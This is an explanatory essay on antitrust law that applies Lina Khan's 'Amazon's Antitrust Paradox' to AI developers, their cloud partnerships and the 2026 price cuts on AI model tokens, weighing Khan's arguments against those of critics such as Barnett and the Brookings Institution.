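# Lina Khan's "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox" Applied to AI Labs and Their Cloud Partnerships

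## What "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox" argued

In January 2017 Lina Khan, then a student at Yale Law School, published a long article on US antitrust law, which restrains monopolies and protects competition between firms. *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (Khan, 2017) argued that courts and officials had come to read that law so narrowly that a company like Amazon could escape it. Khan claimed that selling below cost for years may be a rational route to monopoly, and that a company that owns infrastructure its rivals depend on can use it against them. She later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, and under her it opened an inquiry into AI partnerships in 2024. AI is an obvious place to test both claims, because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have sold services at a loss, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computing power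 to AI developers, invest in them and compete with them.

### The consumer welfare standard

Khan took her title from Robert Bork's *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), the book she was answering. Through the end of the 1960s, courts and agencies believed that the structure of a market shapes how firms behave. They thought that a few dominant firms could more easily collude, block newcomers and put pressure on suppliers and workers, so courts stopped mergers that would produce such markets. Bork and other lawyers and economists around the University of Chicago, known as the "Chicago School", disagreed, and their ideas won wide acceptance in the 1970s and 1980s. They argued that a firm's size mostly reflects its efficiency and that high prices attract new competitors, so market power seldom lasts.

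Bork held that antitrust law had one legitimate goal, consumer welfare, and the Supreme Court adopted the phrase in 1979. Under the resulting consumer welfare standard, judges assess how a firm's conduct affects consumers, in practice mostly by looking at price and output. Khan points out that Bork used the phrase to mean the efficiency of the whole economy. He did not count money that passes from buyers to a monopolist as a loss, since the monopolist's owners are consumers too. Courts and agencies focused on prices instead, because they are easier to measure.

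Khan's main objection is that officials who look for high prices will find harm only once a firm has enough power to raise them, when competition is much harder to restore than it would have been to protect. They will miss a company that cuts prices while it gathers power. She also argues that Congress was concerned with more than high prices when it passed the Sherman Act of 1890, the founding antitrust statute. US prices had been stable or slowly falling in the years before, and the speeches she quotes from the period dwell on private power over trade and on keeping markets open to small firms. She would have officials examine the competitive process itself: barriers to entry, conflicts of interest, gatekeepers, control over data and bargaining power. Khan grants that agencies already look at quality and innovation when they review mergers, but thinks such concerns rarely drive a case.

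### How courts came to doubt predatory pricing

Predatory pricing means selling below cost to drive out or discipline rivals, with the aim of gaining market power. Congress legislated against it in 1914 and 1936, and when the Supreme Court decided *Utah Pie* in 1967, a plaintiff could still win such a case without showing that prices would later rise. Utah Pie sold frozen pies in Salt Lake City more cheaply than its competitors could. Continental Baking and others responded by selling below cost there while keeping prices at or above cost elsewhere. One of them also sent a spy into Utah Pie's plant, which the Court took as evidence of an intent to injure. Utah Pie won. But its share of the local market had fallen from 66.5% before the price war to 45.3% after, so the Court had protected a near-monopolist from rivals who were taking its market share. Khan concedes that the result looked perverse.

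Chicago School critics argued that predatory pricing brings certain losses but uncertain gains. In their view, a predator profits only if its rivals give up and it can then charge monopoly prices for long enough to recover its losses, even though those prices attract new competitors. Bork thought that predatory pricing probably did not exist.

The Supreme Court adopted this reasoning in *Matsushita* (1986), in which Zenith, an American electronics maker, accused Japanese firms of conspiring to sell at predatory prices in the United States. The justices found such a scheme implausible by five votes to four. The majority, citing Bork, wrote that predatory schemes are "rarely tried, and even more rarely successful". It also worried that judges would mistake ordinary price-cutting for predation and so discourage the competition that antitrust law exists to promote. The Court was deciding whether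 Zenith had enough evidence of a conspiracy to go to trial, but lower courts soon applied its reasoning to firms acting alone.

*Brooke Group* (1993) turned the scepticism into a test. Liggett, a cigarette company, had introduced generic cigarettes at about 30% below the price of branded ones. It said that Brown & Williamson then sold generics at a loss to force Liggett's prices up and protect its own profits on brands. A jury agreed, the trial judge overruled it, and the Supreme Court sided with the judge. A plaintiff must now prove both of the following:

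- **A price below cost.** The Supreme Court has not settled which measure of cost to use. Most appeals courts use average variable cost, the cost per unit that rises with output, leaving out fixed costs.
- **Likely recoupment.** The seller must be likely to earn back its losses through later prices above the competitive level, including the time value of the money.

The second requirement amounts to an investment calculation. If a seller loses L today and expects extra profits of π₁, π₂ and so on in later years, the scheme is profitable only if the sum of πₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ exceeds L, where r is the yearly return the money could have earned elsewhere. At 10% a year, a seller that loses $100 million needs about $259 million in extra profit to break even if all of it arrives ten years later. Plaintiffs have brought and won far fewer cases since 1993. Khan found only one recent case in which the defendant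 had tried and failed to end the suit before trial, Spirit Airlines' suit against Northwest, which was decided on appeal in 2005.

### Why a platform might choose to lose money

Amazon did not behave like the firm in Bork's model. It lost money for its first seven years, and its founder, Jeff Bezos, told shareholders at the outset that he would put growth first. In 2011, analysts estimated that each member of Prime, its delivery scheme, paid $79 a year but cost Amazon at least $90. Members bought about 150% more from the site after joining. Investors did not mind the losses, and in 2015 its shares traded at more than 900 times earnings.

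Khan explains this by the economics of platforms, the businesses that connect buyers with sellers. Many platforms have network effects, so each new user makes the service more useful to the others. They also collect data that help them improve the service and enter new markets. An early lead therefore tends to grow, and a firm unwilling to take losses at the start may lose the market. Khan also cites Uber, which had an operating loss of $470 million on revenue of $415 million, according to figures that came out in 2015. Uber sometimes collected less from a passenger than it paid the driver, so the fare was below variable cost.

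Investors who pay for such losses must expect the money back, and Khan treats their confidence as evidence that recoupment is likely. That evidence is weaker than she suggests, because a share price reflects expected profit from any source. Investors could have been betting on Amazon's cloud business, which by her own figures earned 67% of the company's operating income in early 2016 on less than a tenth of its revenue.

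Khan's argument about where courts look for recoupment is stronger. Judges generally look for a price rise on the same product within a few years, but Amazon could wait a decade, and it could recover the money on other products or from suppliers. It could also charge each customer a different price, which would leave no common price for a court to track. By one count Amazon already changed prices more than 2.5 million times a day, though Khan found no public evidence that it set them for individual customers. Waiting would add interest to the losses, but Amazon would have more years and more ways to recover them.

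### E-books, and the case against Khan's reading

Khan's fullest example begins in late 2007, when Amazon launched the Kindle e-reader and priced bestselling e-books at $9.99. New hardbacks cost $12 to $30. At first, $9.99 roughly matched what Amazon paid for many titles, because publishers sold it e-books at 20% less than the print equivalent. In 2009 publishers ended the discount but Amazon kept its price, so it might pay $14.99 for a title and lose $5 on every copy. Through 2009 it sold around 90% of all e-books.

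Publishers feared that readers would come to expect every book to cost $9.99. Five of the six largest made a deal with Apple under which they set retail prices and Apple kept 30%, and publishers then pressed Amazon to adopt the same model. In 2012 the Department of Justice sued Apple and the five publishers for colluding. The department also looked at Amazon's conduct and found no persuasive evidence of predatory pricing, because Amazon's e-book business as a whole had been profitable from the start. Officials regarded the cheap bestsellers as loss leaders, which a shop sells at a loss to attract customers who will buy other things.

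Khan thinks the comparison with a shop is misleading because buying a Kindle and a cheap e-book gives a customer more reason to return than buying discounted socks at Walmart does. Copy protection ties the e-book to certain devices, and each purchase gives Amazon data for its recommendations. When she wrote, Amazon still had about 65% of e-book sales and 74% of the e-reader market. Sony had closed its US e-book store, and Barnes & Noble had cut spending on its Nook e-reader by 74%.

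On how Amazon might have recouped its losses, Khan cites reporting that it raised prices on scholarly and small-press books in 2013 and demanded new fees from the publisher Hachette for basic services such as a pre-order button. She does not show that these measures made up the losses, and she admits that outsiders cannot tell whether e-book prices rose. She argues that a court could not tell either. This is a reason to doubt the recoupment test, but it does not prove that Amazon would have failed it.

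The most detailed reply is by Atkinson and Ward (2023), in *The Flawed Analysis Underlying Calls for Antitrust Reform*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that discloses Amazon as one of its funders. They start from the economics of two-sided markets, where a business must attract two groups who each want the other to be there, such as drivers and passengers on a ride-hailing app. These businesses usually charge one side little, even less than cost, and earn their money from the other. Atkinson and Ward argue that Amazon did this by subsidising readers and charging publishers promotional fees. On their account, what Khan calls recoupment was the ordinary price structure of a two-sided market, and a low price to one side is not by itself evidence of predatory pricing.

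Atkinson and Ward also question the market definition and Amazon's motive. E-books made up less than 1% of book sales in 2008, when Amazon had about 18% of US book retailing and Barnes & Noble had 23%. They cite an estimate that a 10% rise in e-book prices increases sales of printed books by 20%, which suggests that the two formats compete. Barnes & Noble, Kobo and Apple all entered the e-book market in 2009 and 2010, and the only significant player to leave was Sony, in 2014. Amazon held its price at $9.99 while publishers raised theirs, rather than cutting it to below cost.

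The note contains answers to some of this. Khan would let a platform defend below-cost prices as a way to build demand to an efficient scale, which covers much of the problem of attracting both sides of the market. She counts the fees on publishers as part of the harm, because publishers with less money take fewer risks and readers get a narrower choice. Atkinson and Ward also accept her premise about lock-in, since they expect readers to stay with one system because copy protection makes books hard to move. They cite the more than 80 tablets that came out in 2011 as evidence that entry was cheap, but that evidence covers only the cost of building a device. A newcomer would also have to win over readers whose books were on a Kindle.

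The timing is harder for Khan to explain because, according to her own footnote, Amazon clearly sold e-books below cost only from 2009, when it already led the market. Those losses may have helped Amazon defend its lead, but they can hardly have created it.

Her second example fits the classic pattern of predation better. Quidsi, the owner of Diapers.com, turned down Amazon's offer to buy it in 2009. Amazon then cut its prices for baby products by up to 30%, and Quidsi's executives calculated that Amazon would lose $100 million on nappies in three months. Quidsi sold itself to Amazon, largely out of fear and despite a higher bid from Walmart. The FTC allowed the deal, and within about fifteen months Amazon had reduced a 30% discount to 20%. Atkinson and Ward answer that physical shops sold nappies too, and that Quidsi was also losing money on them.

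### Competing with one's own customers

Khan's other argument concerns vertical integration, in which one firm operates at several stages of a supply chain. Chicago School writers saw little danger in it. They reasoned that a monopolist can collect its monopoly profit only once, because if it already charges as much as buyers will pay, adding a margin at the next stage loses sales. They concluded that such a firm must be seeking efficiency when it buys its distributor. The older worry was that a flour mill with its own bakery could overcharge rival bakers, sell them worse flour or refuse to serve them.

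Khan revives that worry for Amazon, whose rivals are also its customers. Independent merchants sell through Amazon Marketplace because the shoppers are there, and Amazon sells competing goods on the same site. One merchant's sales of stuffed-animal pillows fell from up to 100 a day to 20 after Amazon began offering the same product at the same price, with better placement. Amazon can see what shoppers search for, return to and leave in their baskets, so outside sellers bear the risk of trying new products and Amazon can copy the successes. Khan finds a similar pattern in Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business. According to press reports, Amazon could see which start-ups were using more of its computing power and used that knowledge when deciding where to invest.

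Khan acknowledged that information on these practices was limited, and most of her evidence is press coverage of single products. Atkinson and Ward offer broader figures: Amazon's own brands made up only about 1% of sales in its store in 2019, and the number of Marketplace sellers passed six million by 2021. They argue that a platform that mistreats sellers will lose them and, as a result, lose shoppers, and that copying lowers prices. The low share of own-brand goods is evidence against the claim that Amazon systematically displaces its merchants. The growth in sellers is weaker evidence, since merchants with nowhere else to sell would join too.

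### The two remedies

Khan presents a choice. Either the law keeps platform markets competitive, or it accepts that a few platforms will dominate and regulates them.

On the first path she would drop the recoupment requirement for dominant platforms that sell below cost, and she suggests that courts might go further and presume predation. A platform might count as dominant with more than, "say", 40% of any line of service; her examples are cloud computing and ride-sharing. She would measure the share locally, so that a ride-sharing company with 35% of the country but 75% of Nashville would be dominant in Nashville. She endorses no particular measure of cost. The company could rebut the presumption with a business justification:

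- compensating buyers for the risk of trying a new product;
- expanding demand until an entrant reaches economies of scale;
- keeping prices at competitive levels while it expects its costs to fall;
- matching a competitor's price.

For vertical integration, Khan proposes that agencies review any merger that hands over certain kinds or amounts of data, whatever the price of the deal. Her stricter option is structural separation, a "prophylactic" ban on a dominant platform competing with the businesses that depend on it. Amazon would have to split its retail arm from Marketplace. She models this on banking law, which since 1956 has kept companies that own banks out of most other business, partly for fear that a bank would use its lending to favour its affiliates. Atkinson and Ward expect a split to hurt the merchants it is meant to help, because Amazon's loss leaders draw shoppers to the site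 and no single merchant would pay for them.

The second path is to treat platforms as utilities. Of the traditional tools, Khan prefers a nondiscrimination rule, which would require platforms to serve all customers, including rivals, on fair and equal terms, as railways and telephone companies had to. Regulators could apply it to Marketplace and Amazon Web Services separately. She thinks price ceilings would be difficult to set and investment requirements probably unnecessary.

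A lighter version is the essential facilities doctrine, under which a monopolist must share an asset that competitors in a neighbouring market need. Courts use a four-part test from *MCI v. AT&T*: a monopolist controls the facility, a competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it, the monopolist denies the competitor its use, and sharing it is feasible. Khan expects that at least one Amazon business would meet every condition except perhaps the first, because courts define a monopolist narrowly. Denial also looks doubtful, because Amazon sells rivals access to its warehouses, Marketplace and cloud, and Khan's complaint is mostly about the terms. The Supreme Court also disavowed the doctrine in passing in 2004. Khan judged that stronger antitrust rules were more feasible in the short run.

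The FTC, under Khan, sued Amazon in September 2023. Its complaint adopted her argument that merchants cannot afford to leave the platform and need Amazon's delivery service to be seen there. The complaint left out predatory pricing, and its central charge, that Amazon keeps prices high by punishing sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere, fits easily within the consumer welfare standard. According to Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, both sides have filed final pretrial answers for a trial before a judge in Seattle on 29 March 2027, though Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute between them over whether to keep the late-March start.

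## Three views on whether the argument fits AI

Since 2023 Khan has argued that a few large technology companies control what AI developers need, much as Amazon controls what its merchants need. Her critics reply that new AI companies keep appearing, often with funding from those large companies, and that officials who step in now are guessing at harms that have not happened. A commentary from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, accepts that there is a conflict of interest but favors a fair-access rule over a break-up.

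### Control of the inputs

Khan argued in the *New York Times* in May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, that officials should apply pressure early. She feared that a few companies would dominate AI as Google, Meta and Apple had come to dominate the internet. Bove (2023), in *Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way*, quotes her warning that a handful of businesses "control the necessary raw materials" for AI, meaning cloud services, computing power and large stores of data.

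Her models were two older cases. The government sued IBM in 1969, when it had 70% of the computer market, and under that pressure IBM began to sell its software separately from its machines. AT&T settled a suit in 1982 by giving up its 23 local telephone companies. Bove cites a study that found telecommunications patenting rose 19% between 1981 and 1990, after being flat or falling for a decade. Both companies had been dominant for years when the government sued, so these cases support breaking up an established monopoly better than they support acting before one exists.

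In June 2023 staff at the FTC described how control of inputs might work. They named three things that the developer of a large model needs: data, skilled engineers and computing power. Established companies have years of their users' data, and only a handful of firms offer cloud computing. A small company can sometimes adapt an existing model on consumer hardware, but somebody must first have trained that model and be willing to share or sell it. The staff thought that a company with a strong position could exploit it in several ways:

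- combining new AI tools with its established products, so that a rival's stand-alone tool is worth less;
- favouring itself and its partners over new entrants when it rents out computing power;
- charging customers heavily to move their data to another cloud;
- buying young rivals instead of competing with them;
- releasing a model openly to attract users, then closing it once they depend on it.

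Favouritism in supplying computing power most resembles Khan's complaint about how Amazon treats its merchants. The staff also expected network effects, because a model that has served more users may give better answers. They described only what companies could do, and did not accuse any AI developer of doing it.

Khan told an audience at Stanford in November 2023 that AI had "no exemption" from antitrust law, as Crawford (2023) reports in *FTC Chair Lina Khan Delivers a Warning to Big Tech About A.I*. In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to hand over information about their AI investments and partnerships. The orders were part of a 6(b) study, which lets the agency compel answers without accusing anyone of breaking the law. According to Fortune (2024), Khan wanted to know whether the partnerships let dominant firms "exert undue influence or gain privileged access". Axios' *FTC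 chair Khan* (2024) reports that by February she was looking for evidence that Microsoft, Google and Amazon made their investments conditional on cloud spending, board seats or exclusivity.

Those three companies operate at nearly every stage of the AI supply chain. According to Ramzanali (2025), Amazon designs chips, runs the largest cloud, offers its own AI models and owns places where people use AI, such as its store and smart home devices. Microsoft has the second-largest cloud, its own models and the Office programs. Google also has a phone, a browser and a mobile operating system.

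Khan gives her fullest account of why this matters in *Lina Khan on AI and More*, a conversation with the economist Paul Krugman (2026). She divides the industry into layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Network effects and similar forces can let a few companies dominate one layer. If those companies also operate in layers that would otherwise be competitive, she argues, they can "export their control" up and down the supply chain. This is her 2017 argument about vertical integration, applied to cloud computing instead of Amazon's Marketplace. She grants that integration can have benefits but asks whether the present degree of it makes sense. She mentions a rule of "equal access on equal terms" for a monopolised layer.

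Khan also made an argument that is not in her Amazon article. Amazon, Microsoft and Google earn more from their clouds when AI models use more computing power, so they may not want those models to become efficient. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made this clear to her with a model that rivalled American ones while using much less computing power. The incentive exists but may be weak. A cloud provider that sells its own AI services has to pay for the computing power they use, and if it ignores a cheaper way to run a model, it may lose customers to a company that adopts it. Khan's argument is strongest if the three cloud providers do not compete hard with one another.

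Khan did not tell Krugman that AI companies sell below cost to drive out rivals, and the FTC staff's post does not mention below-cost pricing either. When she wrote about AI and prices in 2023, she worried that companies would use AI to collude or to charge some customers more than others. In these statements, Khan and the FTC staff therefore apply only her 2017 article's argument about infrastructure to AI, not the one about pricing.

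Khan's statements since September 2026 have mostly been about safety. *A Reminder From Lina Khan* (Wright, 2026) reports a post in which she wrote that officials can already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous or defective products. She also cited competition law. In *FTC v. Keppel* (1934), the Supreme Court condemned a form of competition in which a company's rivals lose business unless they copy a practice they feel morally bound to avoid. Khan suggested that an AI developer that behaves dangerously can put its rivals in the same position. Her argument concerns recklessness, so it would apply even to a developer that charged high prices and had a small share of the market.

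In the title of an op-ed she then published, Khan called for officials to use the many existing laws that could restrain the largest AI companies (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, 2026, *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*). In the interview printed in ABC News' *'This Week' Transcript 10-4-26* (2026), she listed laws on product liability, consumer protection, torts, cybersecurity and public nuisance. One can accept this argument and reject her case on competition, or the reverse.

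### The case against acting early

Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026) that competition officials are pursuing offences that nobody has committed. The title refers to a film in which the police arrest people for future crimes. Barnett argues that when a market is just beginning, no harm to competition can yet have occurred, so officials can rely only on predictions.

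The comparison is a little unfair to the FTC, which only gathered information in its inquiry and charged nobody. It fits the Justice Department better. In its case over Google's search business, the department first asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, but later withdrew that request and asked only for notice of such investments.

Barnett's main argument is that the partnerships divide the labour, with the cloud provider supplying the billions of dollars that a start-up needs to train and run a large model but lacks. He notes that even DeepSeek spent an estimated $500 million in all, not the few million dollars first reported. Microsoft began to invest in OpenAI in 2019 and committed about $13 billion. Without Microsoft's money and computing capacity, Barnett suggests, OpenAI "might still be a relatively unknown startup". In December 2025, ChatGPT had about 75%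 of the US market for AI answer services, and some commentators saw it as a threat to Google's search engine. If Barnett is right, the partnership gave an independent company the means to challenge an incumbent, which is the opposite of what Khan fears.

Barnett adds that most developers deal with several cloud providers. OpenAI at first had to use only Microsoft's cloud. In January 2025 the two companies replaced that obligation with a right of first refusal for Microsoft, and in October they dropped that right too. By then OpenAI had signed contracts with Google Cloud and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company. Investors had put an estimated $98.7 billion into independent model developers by August 2025, which Barnett takes as a sign that newcomers can raise the capital they need.

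Barnett accepts that a company can use its power in one market to gain another, but only if it cuts off an equally efficient rival from a necessary input or from customers, so that the rival has to enter two markets to compete in one. His example is Microsoft's campaign against Netscape, the pioneer of the internet browser. Microsoft gave away its own browser with Windows and signed nearly exclusive contracts with the main distributors, which made it hard for Netscape to reach users. Barnett wants evidence of that kind before officials intervene in AI, and he calls his own reading of such a young market "inherently tentative".

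He also doubts that digital monopolies last. Nokia and BlackBerry looked unbeatable in mobile phones until Apple released the iPhone in 2007, and by 2022 Google had almost caught up with Microsoft in office software, with 46% of users to Microsoft's 48%. He cites research showing that Amazon kept its margins on books low for about two decades. This is evidence against the idea that Amazon recouped its losses from book buyers, but not against Khan's suggestion that it could recover the money elsewhere.

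Other sceptics object to the lesson that officials have drawn from the internet's history. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US think tank, quotes Khan's remark that "we are still reeling from the concentration that resulted from Web 2.0", the era of social media and search. It doubts that this justifies acting while AI services are new and the technology is changing unpredictably. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, disputes what the FTC staff wrote about data. It concludes that access to data does not currently keep developers out, because they can find training data in open collections or buy it.

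Under Barnett's division of labour, however, cloud providers have considerable influence over who enters the market if start-ups cannot enter without their money and computing power. Competition for partners among the several providers plausibly limits that influence over OpenAI, which is large enough to choose between them, but it gives less protection to a small developer that no provider has decided to fund.

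### Fair access instead of a break-up

Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) deals with a conflict one step further along the supply chain. AI developers sell access to their models to companies that build applications, and have started selling their own applications too. Cursor, a coding tool, runs largely on Anthropic's models, and since February 2025 it has also competed with Anthropic's own Claude Code. According to the commentary, developers are moving into applications because models have become so alike that selling access to them does not earn enough to pay for the developers' data centres.

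Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service". In 2025 the company cut off Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI was about to buy. An Anthropic executive explained that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic later cut off OpenAI itself, saying it had used Claude to test GPT-5 before launch. Google and OpenAI have similar terms, but theirs only forbid customers to develop competing models.

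Brookings cites an analysis by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had almost 90% of the $37 billion business market for AI models at the end of 2025. Brookings concedes that refusing to supply a model might not work today, because an application company that loses one model can switch to another of similar quality or to a cheap Chinese model that anyone can download. But the three leaders are entering the same application markets, and they might all come to enforce their terms.

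The commentary expects little help from antitrust law, since the Supreme Court has held that even a monopolist does not necessarily break the law by refusing to deal with competitors. Yet it says that a ban on AI developers selling applications "makes no sense", because they bring skills that customers benefit from, especially in coding. It favours a rule from a report by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy group, against "unreasonable discrimination against similarly situated customers". This is a form of the nondiscrimination duty that Khan considered in 2017. Congress would have to pass it, and in March 2026 Brookings thought that unlikely. (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are donors to Brookings, which says that they had no influence on the piece.)

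The rule's effect would depend heavily on how "unreasonable" and "similarly situated" are interpreted. Anthropic could argue that a start-up about to join OpenAI is not situated like its other customers, and that no developer should have to help a rival train a competing model. The rule would therefore protect Cursor more clearly than Windsurf.

The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2023) had earlier made a broader case for this approach. They would apply the law of "networks, platforms, and utilities" to AI. This law sets rules for companies in advance, whereas antitrust enforcement comes after the fact. The professors expect such rules to encourage innovation among the businesses that depend on a network.

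The reasoning behind the Brookings proposal also applies to a cloud provider's stake in an AI developer, though the proposal does not cover that case. A cloud provider that rents computing power to its partner's rivals has a similar motive to give them worse terms, and a similar duty would forbid it. Khan also speaks of equal access, so she and Brookings may disagree less about the remedy than about how far existing law can reach.

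### The two disputes

The views differ on whether selling AI services at a loss can lead to lasting market power. Khan's 2017 reasoning implies that it can when customers find it hard to leave, while Barnett's examples of companies that lost their lead suggest that such power seldom lasts. The Brookings commentary partly supports both views. It describes models as near-commodities that customers can swap, but it expects developers to recover their spending through applications, where they can refuse to supply their competitors.

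The other dispute is whether a cloud provider's stake in an AI developer helps or harms rivals. In Barnett's view, the stake funds a new competitor's entry into the market, while Khan thinks it gives the provider a reason to favour that competitor over every other company that needs its computing power. Both could be true of the same deal. Microsoft's investment may have created a rival to Google and also made it harder for developers without such a backer to keep up.

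## Whether AI services are priced to drive out rivals

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut prices or cancelled increases, while OpenAI was losing more than a dollar for every dollar it took in. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* had already accused AI companies of hooking users with low prices "straight out of the Amazon and Uber playbook". This evidence would not be enough to win a predatory pricing case under *Brooke Group*, which requires a plaintiff to prove both that prices were below cost and that the company was likely to recoup its losses.

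### The price war of 2026

AI developers charge business customers by the token, a small unit of text. They set one price for the tokens a customer sends in and another, usually five or six times higher, for the tokens the model produces. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* lists the summer's changes, given here in dollars per million input tokens:

| Model | Before | After |
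|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna (cheapest) | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra (mid-tier) | $2.50 | $2.00 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol (flagship) | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Google Gemini 3.6 Flash | $1.50 | $0.75 until the end of 2026 |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 5 | $2.00, due to rise to $3.00 | $2.00 |

The price cuts came in the lower tiers, where Chinese developers compete hardest. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026), companies with rising AI bills were switching to cheaper Chinese models. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI might lower its token prices if Anthropic did the same. Google reduced its entry-level consumer subscription from $7.99 to $4.99 a month, according to Sherwood News' *Welcome to the OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google price wars*.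 Cutting prices because customers are leaving is ordinary competition, so the cuts alone are weak evidence of predation.

### Why a loss does not prove a price is below cost

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The two revenue figures are not quite comparable, because when customers buy through a cloud partner, Anthropic counts the whole sale, but OpenAI sometimes counts only its own cut.

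Both companies have also reported much larger net losses, but these are almost no guide to prices because most of each loss was a non-cash charge. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). OpenAI's audited accounts show a net loss of $38.5 billion for 2025 (Zitron, 2026, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*).

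An operating loss mixes costs that the law treats differently. Suppose a developer charges $10 per million tokens and spends $4 per million on inference, which means running the model to answer requests. Training the model cost $900 million, or $9 per million tokens if the developer sells 100 trillion tokens before retiring the model. The developer therefore loses $3 on every million tokens. Yet its price is $6 above its average variable cost, the measure that most appeals courts use, because that measure includes inference but not training. If the developer sold 200 trillion tokens at the same price, training would come to $4.50 per million and it would make a profit of $1.50 per million.

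The published accounts resemble this case. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Jeremy Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.28 billion, so it spent about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元* (Zhao), a Chinese summary of the *Financial Times*' reporting, puts OpenAI's 2025 cost of revenue at $7.5 billion against revenue of about $13 billion, or 58 cents per dollar, and its research and development spending at another $19.2 billion. Cost of revenue is an accounting category and may not equal average variable cost, but it is the nearest public figure, and both companies charged more than that on average. For Anthropic's business as a whole, the filing is hard to reconcile with Axios's earlier claim that a developer effectively loses money on every complex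 query.

An average can still include products that lose money, and subscriptions are the most likely to do so. The monthly fee is flat, but the cost of inference rises with use. Axios describes cheap consumer plans as among the most heavily subsidised, and notes that in February 28% of corporate spending on OpenAI's chat services went through personal plans. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* reports that OpenAI loses money on subscriptions. Neither article gives a cost per subscriber. A court would have to decide whether to judge such a plan alone or together with the rest of the business. The Justice Department took the broader view when it cleared Amazon's cheap e-books because e-books as a whole were profitable.

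Discounted computing power complicates the comparison further. Microsoft reportedly supplies OpenAI at below-market rates, and Anthropic has rented a data centre from Elon Musk's xAI at a reduced price. If the $4 of inference in the invented case would have cost $11 without a partner's discount, the developer's $10 price would pass the test only because the partner had absorbed the $7 difference.

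### Whether training is still a fixed cost

The hypothetical developer passes the test because training counts as a fixed cost. Treating it that way is harder to justify when a model stays competitive for only a few months. OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and by the end of July OpenAI's cheapest model, Luna, matched GPT-5.4's score on one index at about a thirteenth of the token price. A developer that stopped training would soon have nothing it could sell at the old price, so in practice it has to keep paying for new models to keep its customers.

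Training is still better described as a recurring fixed cost than as a variable cost, because a new model costs the same to train whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million. A court that wanted to include it would need a broader measure, such as average avoidable cost, which covers everything the seller could have saved by not supplying the product. That measure would exclude money already spent on the current model but could include the cost of training its successor. If training the successor also cost $9 per million tokens, the invented developer's total cost would be $13 per million tokens, and its price of $10 would be below cost.

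Whether OpenAI appears to price below cost depends heavily on which costs are counted. Its cost of revenue and research spending totaled $26.7 billion in 2025, about twice its revenue. Some of that research was for products that did not yet exist, so charging all of it to current products overstates their cost.

The choice of test now matters much less for Anthropic. In early 2025, it spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue, as Parekh (2026) calculates from its S-1 filing in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*. It would have failed the broader test at that time. In the second quarter of 2026, all its computing, including research, cost $5.6 billion, less than half its revenue of $11.6 billion, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.

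Long contracts for computing power have the opposite effect. Anthropic has signed deals worth $630 billion, and Tully reports that it must pay about 70% of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Once a developer has paid for idle capacity, serving one more customer costs it very little. Inference then starts to look like a fixed cost too, and a test based on average variable cost would allow almost any price above zero.

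### Falling costs or subsidies

The price of using an AI model of a given capability was falling long before the summer of 2026. PYMNTS cites an estimate by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that this price drops roughly 10-fold every year. It also cites Stanford's *AI Index 2025 Report*, which found that the price of using a model at the level of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 by October 2024.

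The price of using a model can fall because the model needs less computing power or because the seller accepts a thinner margin. A 280-fold drop therefore does not rule out subsidies, but they could explain only a small part of it. A seller that began at cost and cut its price that much with no gain in efficiency would recover less than half a cent of each dollar it spent. Anthropic's accounts also show that its cost of serving tokens rose 135% in a year while its revenue rose about 1,300%. If the company were selling more and more below cost, one would expect its costs to grow faster than its revenue.

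The evidence on OpenAI is less clear. Its adjusted operating margin improved from -150% to -109% in the quarter of the price cuts, which would be unlikely if the cuts had been a growing subsidy. However, its costs rose by about $4.1 billion that quarter, more than the $3.3 billion rise in revenue, and the reported figures do not separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of training.

Google's discount on Gemini Flash looks more like a promotion. Google has announced that the price will double from $0.75 to $1.50 on 1 January, and the cost of running the model will presumably not rise to match. This does not show that $0.75 is below cost, because Google may only be giving up part of its profit for a few months.

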